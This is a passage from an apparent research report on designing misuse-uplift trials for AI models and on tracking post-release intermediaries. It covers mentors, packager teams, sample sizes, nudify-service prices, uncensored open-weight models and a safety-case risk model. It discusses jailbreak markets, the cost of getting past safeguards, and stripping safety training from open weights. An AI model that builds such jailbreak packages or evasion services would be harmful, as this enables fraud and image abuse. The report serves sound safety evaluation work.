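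A trial that trains only the treatment arm measures something different from one that trains both, because its result includes the effect of the training. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2024 experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, people with AI also got an hour's training and a document of recommended prompts, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the model, the training and the prompts. This design suits forecasts of what happens after release, as long as nobody attributes the whole gain to the model.

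### A harmless task

Participants need a task that resembles the crime without harming anyone. A hacking trial can use a practice network with no connection to the internet. In a scam trial, consenting adults can play the targets and try to protect an invented account number. An image trial can require an unusual but harmless edit to a picture of a person who does not exist.

The task should keep the steps at which an intermediary would help. For example, if researchers give every participant in a scam trial a working bank account, participants don't need a seller of forged documents to help them open one. Any course or tool the intermediary provides must also be a harmless version made for the task, because a real one would teach participants how to commit the crime.

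An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that nobody would care about the measured uplift if the test environment was unrealistic. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal does not rule out uplift on other routes. The same applies to packages, since finding no uplift from a course is weak evidence that a hosted tool gives none.

### Duration

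A trial with intermediaries needs enough time for someone to write the course or build the tool, and then for novices to learn to use it. Zhang recommends a warm-up period, because people in an unfamiliar environment spend the first part of a session finding their way around. If the trial ends too soon, it may measure only the novices' confusion on the first day and miss the benefit that follows.

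Longer trials give the model more time to change. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests than before, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues note that developers could help by guaranteeing a fixed version for the length of a study. Researchers should also freeze the course or tool, or at least record every change to it.

Testing the same people twice reduces the number of participants needed, but it can make it hard to separate the effect of help from the effect of extra time. In Amazon's trial, one group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Nobody revised without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from a second day's thought. People also cannot unlearn a course, so a trial that introduces one halfway through needs a comparison group that continues without it.

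### What to measure

Researchers should mainly measure whether each participant completes the whole task, and score the steps separately to see where help made a difference. Judges should not know which arm the work came from. In Amazon's trial, at least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had access to the model, and another expert joined when their scores differed too much.

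Researchers should also measure the helper's time. Suppose a mentor has 40 hours a month and one in four novices succeeds. If each novice needs ten hours, the mentor can help four novices a month, and one succeeds. If a model answers the routine questions and each novice needs only two and a half hours, the mentor can help sixteen, and four succeed. The success rate is 25% either way, so a trial that measures only this rate would find no uplift.

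Dropout is also worth recording. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* treats it as a sign of how much people value the help they get. In a misuse trial, it could show whether a mentor keeps novices going after a failure, but not how many more people would attempt the crime.

Observation can be useful even in a trial too small for firm conclusions, as Romero-Severson and colleagues argue from their laboratory pilot. For example, a log of what novices ask the mentor and what they ask the model would show where one could replace the other.

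### Four ways to add an intermediary

| Addition | What it captures | Main cost or weakness | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written course | Knowledge of the task, skill with AI | Cannot correct the reader's mistakes | Tried as training for participants, proposed as something to randomize separately |
| Trained mentor | Feedback, encouragement, some tacit knowledge | Paid hours, and many mentors | Tried in school tutoring, proposed for misuse |
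| Working group | Division of labour, shared discoveries | Many more participants | Tried for attack planning and business tasks |
| Packager team | Tools that one person builds for many | Builders' pay, time and a security risk | Proposed, with partial precedents |

#### A written course

A course is the cheapest intermediary to add because every participant can use the same text. But the trials that have used one cannot show how much the course itself helped. Active Site barred participants from asking outsiders for help but trained both arms in using AI. The Procter & Gamble experiment trained only the people with AI. To separate the effects, researchers would have to randomize the course and the model independently, which produces four groups: neither, model only, course only and both. They should also keep lessons about the task separate from lessons about the model, because lessons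 about the model help only the people who have it.

#### A trained mentor

If each arm of a trial has only one mentor, a difference in results between the arms could come from differences between the two mentors. A trial therefore needs many mentors, with a fixed limit on their hours and rules about what they may do for the novice.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a version of this design in online mathematics lessons by giving an AI tool to tutors, not students. When a student made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see suggested replies based on how experienced teachers think. The tutoring company randomly assigned tutors to work with or without the tool, and the analysis covered 783 tutors and 1,013 students. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated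 tutors.

A misuse trial could copy this design by giving the model only to mentors and measuring what their novices achieve. An ordinary trial, which gives the chatbot to the novice, would not measure help that reaches novices through their mentors. The size of the effect does not carry over to misuse, because the study involved professional tutors teaching school mathematics with 2024 models.

#### A working group

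*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which teams planned a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, and the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could have missed a substantial effect. It also could not measure what teamwork added, because nobody worked alone.

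The Procter & Gamble experiment randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on new product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Together, AI and a colleague added less than the sum of their separate gains (0.61), which suggests that they are substitutes, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle this. The standard errors imply a 95% interval for the interaction of roughly −0.55 to 0.10, which includes zero.

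Researchers also have to decide how many people in a group can use the model. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) describes an experiment that put 435 people into 122 teams. Some teams had no AI, some shared one point of access to ChatGPT, and in others each member had their own. A team with shared access could represent a gang with one AI specialist.

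#### A packager team

A packager team gets a fixed budget and a deadline to build a tool, which novices then use without the team's help. Of the four additions, this one comes closest to measuring the model's total effect, because the model can change the tool itself.

To measure that change, researchers would randomly give some packager teams the new model and others only the models already available. Novices in each arm would get that arm's models and its packagers' tools.

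Two studies are partial precedents. In the RAND retest, researchers, not novices, ran a commercial agent on hacking challenges. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used a ready-made framework of AI agents on practice challenges. With one participant and no control arm, that study cannot measure uplift.

The average result across packager teams may understate how well novices would do in a real market. Suppose 14 of 15 tools give novices a 10% success rate and the last gives 80%. The average is about 15%, but real customers would gradually move to the best tool. Researchers could therefore test that tool again on new novices, since its first users may only have been lucky.

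### Social contact and spillover

Forums, mentors and groups make a trial more realistic, but they break the usual analysis's assumption that one participant's treatment does not affect another's result. For example, a control participant who gets a working method from a friend in the treatment arm has benefited from the model.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish this kind of spillover from contamination, in which people in the control arm use the forbidden AI themselves. Both usually make uplift look smaller. Suppose 10% of participants would succeed without the model and 22% would succeed with it. If a quarter of the control arm gets enough help from the treatment arm to match its success rate, the control arm's overall success rate rises to 13% and measured uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 9.

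The interviewees suggested several remedies:

- Monitor whether the control arm uses AI, and remove people who break the rules.
- Offer an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to cheating without a penalty.
- Keep the arms apart with staggered schedules or by recruiting in different places.
- Provide restricted laptops or block websites.
- Design payments that reward following the rules.

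Each remedy has a drawback. Prizes for success, for example, imitate an offender's motivation but also tempt the control arm to cheat. Excluding the cheats can bias the result if they were the most determined people in that arm, so researchers should also report a result that keeps everyone in the arm to which they were assigned.

Keeping the arms apart is hard if participants can post on forums and talk to whomever they like. One solution, which the interviewees did not propose, is to randomize whole groups. Everyone in a group gets the same access, and members can talk to each other but not to other groups. Each group could have its own forum and mentor. A mentor should never work in both arms, because they could learn a method from a novice who has the model and teach it to one who doesn't.

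Movement between arms limited which effects the tutoring trial could estimate. Wang and colleagues randomized tutors, but a student could have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in the next. The researchers therefore could not estimate the tool's effect on students' end-of-year test scores and relied on results from individual sessions.

### How many people each comparison needs

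Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% succeed with neither the package nor the model, 4% with the model alone, 10% with the package alone and 22% with both. For 80% power and a 5% two-sided significance level, the approximate number of people in each arm is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. For 10% against 22%, that is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1716) / 0.0144, or about 143.

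The interaction is the model's gain with the package minus its gain without it, 12 − 2 = 10 points. This estimate contains the random error of all four groups, so the formula adds four terms instead of two: 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384 + 0.09 + 0.1716) / 0.01, which gives about 250 people per group.

| Question | Difference | People per group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the model add for someone with nothing else? | 2 points | 1,140 | 2,280 |
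| What does the model add for someone with the package? | 12 points | 143 | 286 |
| Does the package change what the model adds? | 10 points | 250 | 1,000 |

For a release decision, it usually makes sense to run the second comparison. It measures what the model adds for offenders who already have help, and here it needs an eighth as many people as the first. The interaction explains why an isolated study had a different result, but a developer doesn't need it to make the decision. With 1,000 people, researchers could instead run the second comparison for a course, a mentor and a hosted tool, which would take 858 people if the success rates were similar.

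Running all four groups with 143 people each would be a poor compromise, because it would use 572 people and have only about a 56% chance of detecting the interaction. Even the second comparison is larger than many existing studies. The median study the interviewees discussed had 110 participants, which would give about a 41% chance of detecting the 12-point gain if split evenly between two arms.

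Researchers who do want to estimate the interaction should specify in advance that they will measure it in percentage points. The model doubles the success rate without the package and multiplies it by 2.2 with the package, so there is hardly any interaction on a ratio scale. A standard logistic regression, which compares odds ratios, would need more than 15,000 people per group to detect it.

The second comparison needs few participants only if the package complements the model. If the package is a substitute and the model raises success from 20% to 21%, detecting the difference would take more than 25,000 people per arm. A small trial would probably find no significant difference, but that would not prove the model safe. If 10% succeeded in each arm of a trial with 143 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points. A developer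 that considers a 5-point gain unacceptable would need a larger trial to rule one out.

Randomizing groups instead of individuals raises all these sample sizes, because members of a group tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ measures how similar members' results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With groups of five and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the second comparison needs about 315 people per arm instead of 143, and the interaction needs about 2,200 people in total. If each group produces one joint result, the second comparison needs 143 groups (715 people) per arm.

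The same correction applies to packager teams, because everyone who uses the same tool is affected by its faults. Suppose tools built without the new model lead to 10% success and tools built with it lead to 30%. If 15 novices use each tool and ρ is 0.2, the trial needs about 15 tools per arm. At $10,000 per packager team, the 30 teams would cost $300,000 before the researchers paid any novices. It would be cheaper to have one team build a tool and hundreds of people test it, but the results would mostly reflect that team's skill.

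### Ethics and secrecy

The more realistic a packager trial is, the more likely it is to produce something criminals could use. One precaution is to have packagers build a tool for a target that exists only in the study, such as an invented software system on an isolated network. Novices would use the tool on the researchers' computers, nobody could take a copy home, and the researchers would delete it afterwards. An outside reviewer should be able to stop the work if the tool becomes useful against real targets.

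Packagers should not have to find new jailbreaks, because those jailbreaks would also work outside the study. Researchers can instead give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse and keep it inside the isolated system. This makes the packagers' job easier than a real seller's, and researchers should say so in the trial's report.

These precautions are weaker in biology, where a tool that guides novices through a harmless procedure might also help with a dangerous one. It may be better to have experts judge separate parts of such a tool than to assemble it and give it to novices. Researchers also can't delete what participants have learned, so they should vet participants and preferably test skills that ordinary courses already teach.

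Buying a real criminal package would save researchers from building one, but it would pay an offender and might expose participants to malicious software. In trials of scams and image abuse, researchers need consent from anyone who plays a target or appears in a picture. Mentors and packagers also need protection, since the work may expose them to disturbing material.

Secrecy makes these trials harder to judge. Three of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues pass on proposals for advisory boards of scientific and security experts, who would review what is safe to publish, and for tiered reporting, which would give sensitive details only to approved readers.

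Most of what readers need to know about intermediaries is not sensitive. Researchers can publish how many hours of mentoring each arm received, whether participants could talk to each other and how much the packagers spent, while keeping the course, the tool and the successful prompts confidential. Zhang also proposes a public registry in which developers would record the offender they have in mind before seeing the results. If the registry also recorded the help given to each arm, outsiders could check whether a developer had changed the comparison afterwards.

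## How to track intermediaries after release and update the risk estimate

A packager team in a trial can show what a few skilled people build in a few weeks, but not what thousands of strangers will build over the next year. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a similar point about open-weight models. Evaluators test the model before release. Other people can then remove its safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, and nobody has to test the altered version before people use it.

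The supply of altered models can also change suddenly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts models on a large sharing site whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. In the 22 months before November 2025, people published about 89 such models a month. Then someone released a tool that automated most of the work, and over the next four and a half months people published about 338 a month. A forecast based on the old rate would have been too low by almost a factor of four.

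### What to watch

| Indicator | What it shows | How it misleads | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | What customers have to spend | Demand, quality and computing costs also change prices | Sellers, researchers who record their price lists |
| Sellers and buyers | The size of the supply and how many people it reaches | One operator may use many names, and one buyer many accounts | Marketplaces, payment and sign-in companies |
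| Site traffic | Interest in a service | Many visitors never buy, and private channels are missing | Traffic-analysis, search and hosting companies |
| Guides in circulation | What people are trying to teach | Guides may be copied, out of date or fraudulent | Forums, messaging platforms, academic archives |
| Accounts banned by developers | Misuse that a developer detected | Better detection looks like more misuse | AI developers |
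| Confirmed incidents | Harm that happened | News coverage is selective, and the model is often unknown | Police, victims' groups, incident databases |

The number of sellers depends on the definition. Ding and Suresh cite more than 200 nudify tools but over 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes for customers. Counts also change when researchers revise their work. In July 2026 ISD reported that 181 nudify sites were accessible from the UK on 1 April, but in August it revised that count to 163. Comparing 163 with a later count of 181 would show 11% growth that might not be real.

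Ordinary companies probably have the best records on buyers. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's sign-in worked on 53. Payment companies could count paying customers, which would be more informative than counting visits. Outside researchers would need these companies' cooperation, and card records would still omit cryptocurrency sales.

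Finished tools are a better indicator than the models behind them. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. People created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, when the models became easier to install and before the surge in new models. A language model sorted these projects and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels, so the trend is more useful than the exact share classified as malicious.

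A surge in guides does not prove that a method works. One member of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that most people who try these money-making schemes fail, and that a few become "gurus" who pretend to be successful. A guide is stronger evidence if several people independently report following it and getting a result with a current model.

The number of accounts a developer bans is hard to interpret without knowing what share of abusive accounts it detects. Suppose a developer bans 100 accounts one year and 200 the next. If it caught 10% of abusive accounts in the first year and 20% in the second, there were 1,000 abusive accounts in both years. A banned account may also belong to a reseller with dozens of customers, or to someone the developer has already banned five times. Hughes and colleagues note that AI companies generally do not publish the data behind their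 reports, so outsiders can't correct for these factors.

Incidents are the closest of these indicators to harm, but they arrive late. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database. Contributors submit media reports, which volunteer editors review and group by incident. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents from 4,406 reports, and malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share. A fraud that no journalist covers will usually be missing, and a report that "AI" was involved may not identify the model or the service. The database is therefore more useful for finding new kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are.

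### What a price can reveal

Hughes and colleagues suggest that tracking the price of an illicit image service over time could show how well some safeguards work. They cite a 2023 forum advertisement for AI-made nude pictures of any woman the customer chose, at prices from $1 for one picture to $75 for 90. If anyone could have made such pictures easily and for free, the seller would have had few customers. A price above the cost of production may therefore reflect how much trouble safeguards cause people who work alone.

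Google tested a similar idea on fake accounts more than ten years ago. It required a phone number for some new accounts, and sellers offered accounts that had already passed this check. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the public prices of 14 sellers, which fell by 30% to 40%. Prices returned to their earlier level after Google restricted the types of phone number that sellers used most. The paper recommends monitoring prices for early warning that defences are failing.

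*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) reports that, besides using prices, the researchers bought 4,695 accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled. From these accounts, they learned that the price had dropped because sellers had found a cheap source of phone numbers.

Prices can also rise without any improvement in defences. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what sellers charge to verify fake accounts, made by a different team from the forum study. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because demand rose. An index of advertised prices also would not reflect differences in sellers' success rates. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded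 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% with another. At 26 cents per attempt, the average US price across platforms, a working verification would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second.

Suppose the price of a nude picture falls from $1 to 50 cents. Several explanations are possible, and each predicts other changes:

| Explanation | What else should change | Data that would show it |
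| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker safeguards | Testers get past them with less time or money | Repeated tests of the models that the services use |
| Cheaper computing | Lawful image services get cheaper too | Lawful prices, number of attempts per usable picture |
| More competition | More independent sellers, smaller profit margins | Ownership records, sellers' costs |
| Less demand | Sales fall along with the price | Payment records |

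The prices of lawful image services roughly limit how much of a fall in sellers' prices cheaper computing could explain. *ServImage* (2026), a test of commercial image models, lists prices of about 1.6 to 13.7 cents per request. If sellers pay similar rates and need one request per picture, even free computing would save them at most 13.7 cents, too little to explain a fall of 50 cents. If they need five requests at the highest rate, they spend about 69 cents per picture, and cheaper computing could explain the whole fall.

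*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures safeguards more directly, by how much an attacker should expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a field. It rates safeguards as weak if this costs under $500 and strong if it costs over $5,000. If the cost stays the same while the price of a service falls, weaker safeguards are an unlikely cause. A growing business can cut its prices even if safeguards haven't changed, because it pays for the jailbreak once and spreads the cost across all its customers. For example, a $5,000 jailbreak adds 50 cents to the cost of each picture if the seller makes 10,000, but only 5 cents if it makes 100,000.

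The published prices since 2023 do not form a usable series. Gibson and colleagues' 2024 average was 31 cents at the cheapest paid level, while an article from USENIX, a computing association, gives an average of 64 cents for nudify sites. ISD's 2026 report mentions prices from as little as $1. These figures cover different sites and levels of service, so the apparent fall and later rise are not reliable evidence of a trend. The product is also changing. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that more and more sites turn a single photograph into a short explicit video and charge through subscriptions or coins. A useful index would need to follow the same product from the same sellers.

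A bigger problem with using these prices to judge one company's safeguards is that most nudify services seem to run on open-weight models, so their prices depend on the easiest suitable model in circulation. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Its developer filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022, but the earlier versions became the main models for making sexual images of people without their consent. Filtering the new version's data could hardly raise the price of images made with the old ones.

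A developer of a hosted model would learn more from the price of jailbreaks or resold access to that model, but it should still compare similar products. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious AI services by Lin and colleagues, found subscriptions from $5 to $199 a month. Services that relied on jailbreaks often cost less than those with specially tuned models, and sellers undercut one another. If sellers switched from tuned models to jailbreaks, the average price could fall even if the price of each type of service stayed the same.

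### How the safety-case uplift model works

These indicators affect a risk estimate only if they change a number in it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, provides a simple model with suitable numbers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. The model in this one compares the time it takes to cause harm with the time people are willing to spend.

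The developer starts with the world without the AI assistant. Experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed after spending a given amount of time, and how much time different novices would spend before giving up. They also estimate the number of attempts in a year and the damage from each success. The expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how attempts are spread over different amounts of time. The integral is the average chance of success. (The printed formula for the world without AI uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake.)

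Next, the developer replaces p(t) with a curve for people who have the assistant without safeguards. These people reach the same chance of success sooner, so more of them reach it before giving up.

The developer then adds the time it takes to get past the safeguards, which it estimates by paying skilled testers to try. Suppose a novice needs 50 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes ten days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 15 days in total, the novice needs 25 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who would give up after three weeks never reaches it. The uplift is the expected damage with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected damage without any assistant.

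Clymer and colleagues fix the number of attempts, count only people who spend more than two weeks on one, and assume that the assistant affects risk only through time. A hosted service breaks these assumptions because it attracts people who would never spend two weeks on an attempt, and it adds money and trust as factors.

### Adding a hosted service

The formula can still account for a service if a is the number of people who would commit the crime if it were easy enough, rather than the number who attempt it today. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, of whom 1% would spend at least 200 hours on it, 10% at least 20 hours and 40% at least one hour. Then 100 people attempt the task if it takes 200 hours without help, 1,000 if the model cuts this to 20 hours, and 4,000 if a hosted service cuts it to one hour.

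The 4,000 overestimates the number of successful crimes because it assumes a free service that always works. Suppose 60% of the 4,000 would pay the price, and half of those who pay get nothing. People who won't pay or who lose their money can still use the model themselves, but only a quarter of them would spend the 20 hours (1,000 of the 4,000). Suppose also that 30% of attempts with a working service succeed, as do 50% of attempts by people who use the model themselves.

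| Correction | With the service | With the model directly | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,000 attempts | 0 | 4,000 attempts |
| Price | 2,400 attempts | 400 attempts | 2,800 attempts |
| Fraud by sellers | 1,200 attempts | 700 attempts | 1,900 attempts |
| Failure | 360 successes | 350 successes | 710 successes |

With the model but no service, 1,000 attempts would lead to 500 successes. With neither, 100 attempts would lead to 50. So the model adds 450 successes by itself, and the service adds another 210. If nobody could have built the service without the model, all 660 count toward the model's total effect.

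A bad service can even reduce the number of crimes. If only 10% of attempts with a working service succeeded, there would be 470 crimes, compared with 500 without any service. Some people who would have succeeded by working with the model for 20 hours would instead pay for the bad service and then give up.

The model also shows which indicators are worth following. Prices affect how many people pay, test purchases and customers' complaints help estimate the fraud rate, and tests of the service help estimate how often it fails. If fraud fell from 50% to 20% because buyers had learned which sellers to trust, the total would rise 18%, from 710 to 836, with no change in the AI model.

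The share of people who would spend an hour is probably the hardest figure to estimate. If it were 15% instead of 40%, the starting figure would be 1,500 attempts, not 4,000. Payment records from a service that police have shut down could help, since they would show how many people paid when the crime was that easy. Surveys of offending could provide a second estimate.

### When to reassess

Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing safeguards after release. Their testers could search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as real offenders might. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a jailbreak defeated all the safeguards at once, but risk took three months to pass the limit, so the one-month deadline was short enough.

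That delay exists because each simulated attempt takes a long time. If a service cuts an attempt to an hour, many people could cause harm before the month is over. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. For image abuse or simple fraud, a developer would need to respond within hours or days, and may have to reduce the risk before release rather than correct it later.

Several events should trigger a new assessment:

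- A working package removes a step at which novices used to fail, or greatly reduces the time they need.
- The price of a jailbreak or an unrestricted account falls within the budget of the offender in the risk estimate. Clymer and colleagues' novice has less than $30,000, but a person who wants to harass a classmate may have $20.
- A part of the crime that does not involve AI gets easier, for example because forged documents become cheaper.
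- Someone with less skill than the assessment assumed causes harm with the model's help.
- A new agent or tuning method lets people build packages that the original packager teams could not.
- A fixed period passes, such as six months, even if nobody has noticed a change.

The last trigger is necessary because private groups and careful sellers may not appear in any of the indicators. For the other triggers, the developer should decide in advance how large a change requires a reassessment, since it will be under pressure to explain away bad news about a successful product. If only the fraud rate has changed, the developer can recalculate the risk without a new trial. If a new kind of tool has appeared, the developer should give novices a harmless version of it and measure how they do.

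### What a developer can still change

A company that hosts its own model can look for accounts that seem to serve many customers, ban them, require proof of identity and update its filters. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company also pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice. If all this fails, it can withdraw the model. These measures work only on its own service, so a banned seller may move to another company's model. After a ban, the company should check whether, and how well, the seller's package still works, instead of counting the ban as a crime prevented.

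Most of these measures are unavailable for an open-weight model. According to *MAIAM*, a company can detect someone removing safeguards through its own tuning service and cut off their access, but it can't do this when someone alters downloaded weights. The developer can ask sharing sites to delete altered versions, but copies spread quickly. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 per original. One account that had published 936 of the copies disappeared from the site, but further copies remained elsewhere.

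Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, so a sharing site could reduce the supply more by acting against them than by acting against the more than 1,000 original makers. But some accounts that repackage these models also repackage many ordinary ones. The developer can't expect much documentation from people who alter its model. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model descriptions from the sharing site Hugging Face, and only 2,672 had a section on risks or limitations that was not a copy of another.

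Most of the useful decisions about an open-weight model therefore come before release. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data can prevent misuse more robustly, though it considers protections for open-weight models immature overall. After release, the developer can filter the next model more strictly or pay for better defences, such as software that finds and fixes security flaws. In the uplift model, these defences reduce either the chance that misuse succeeds or the damage when it does, so they can help even against people who already have the weights.

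A developer could also offer a model as a hosted service for several months before releasing the weights, which can't be undone. During those months it would see some of the packages people build, could test them in a new trial, and could still restrict access. Other companies' hosted models can provide a similar warning. The same update estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a service that criminals build on a hosted model today may be possible on a downloadable model within a year.
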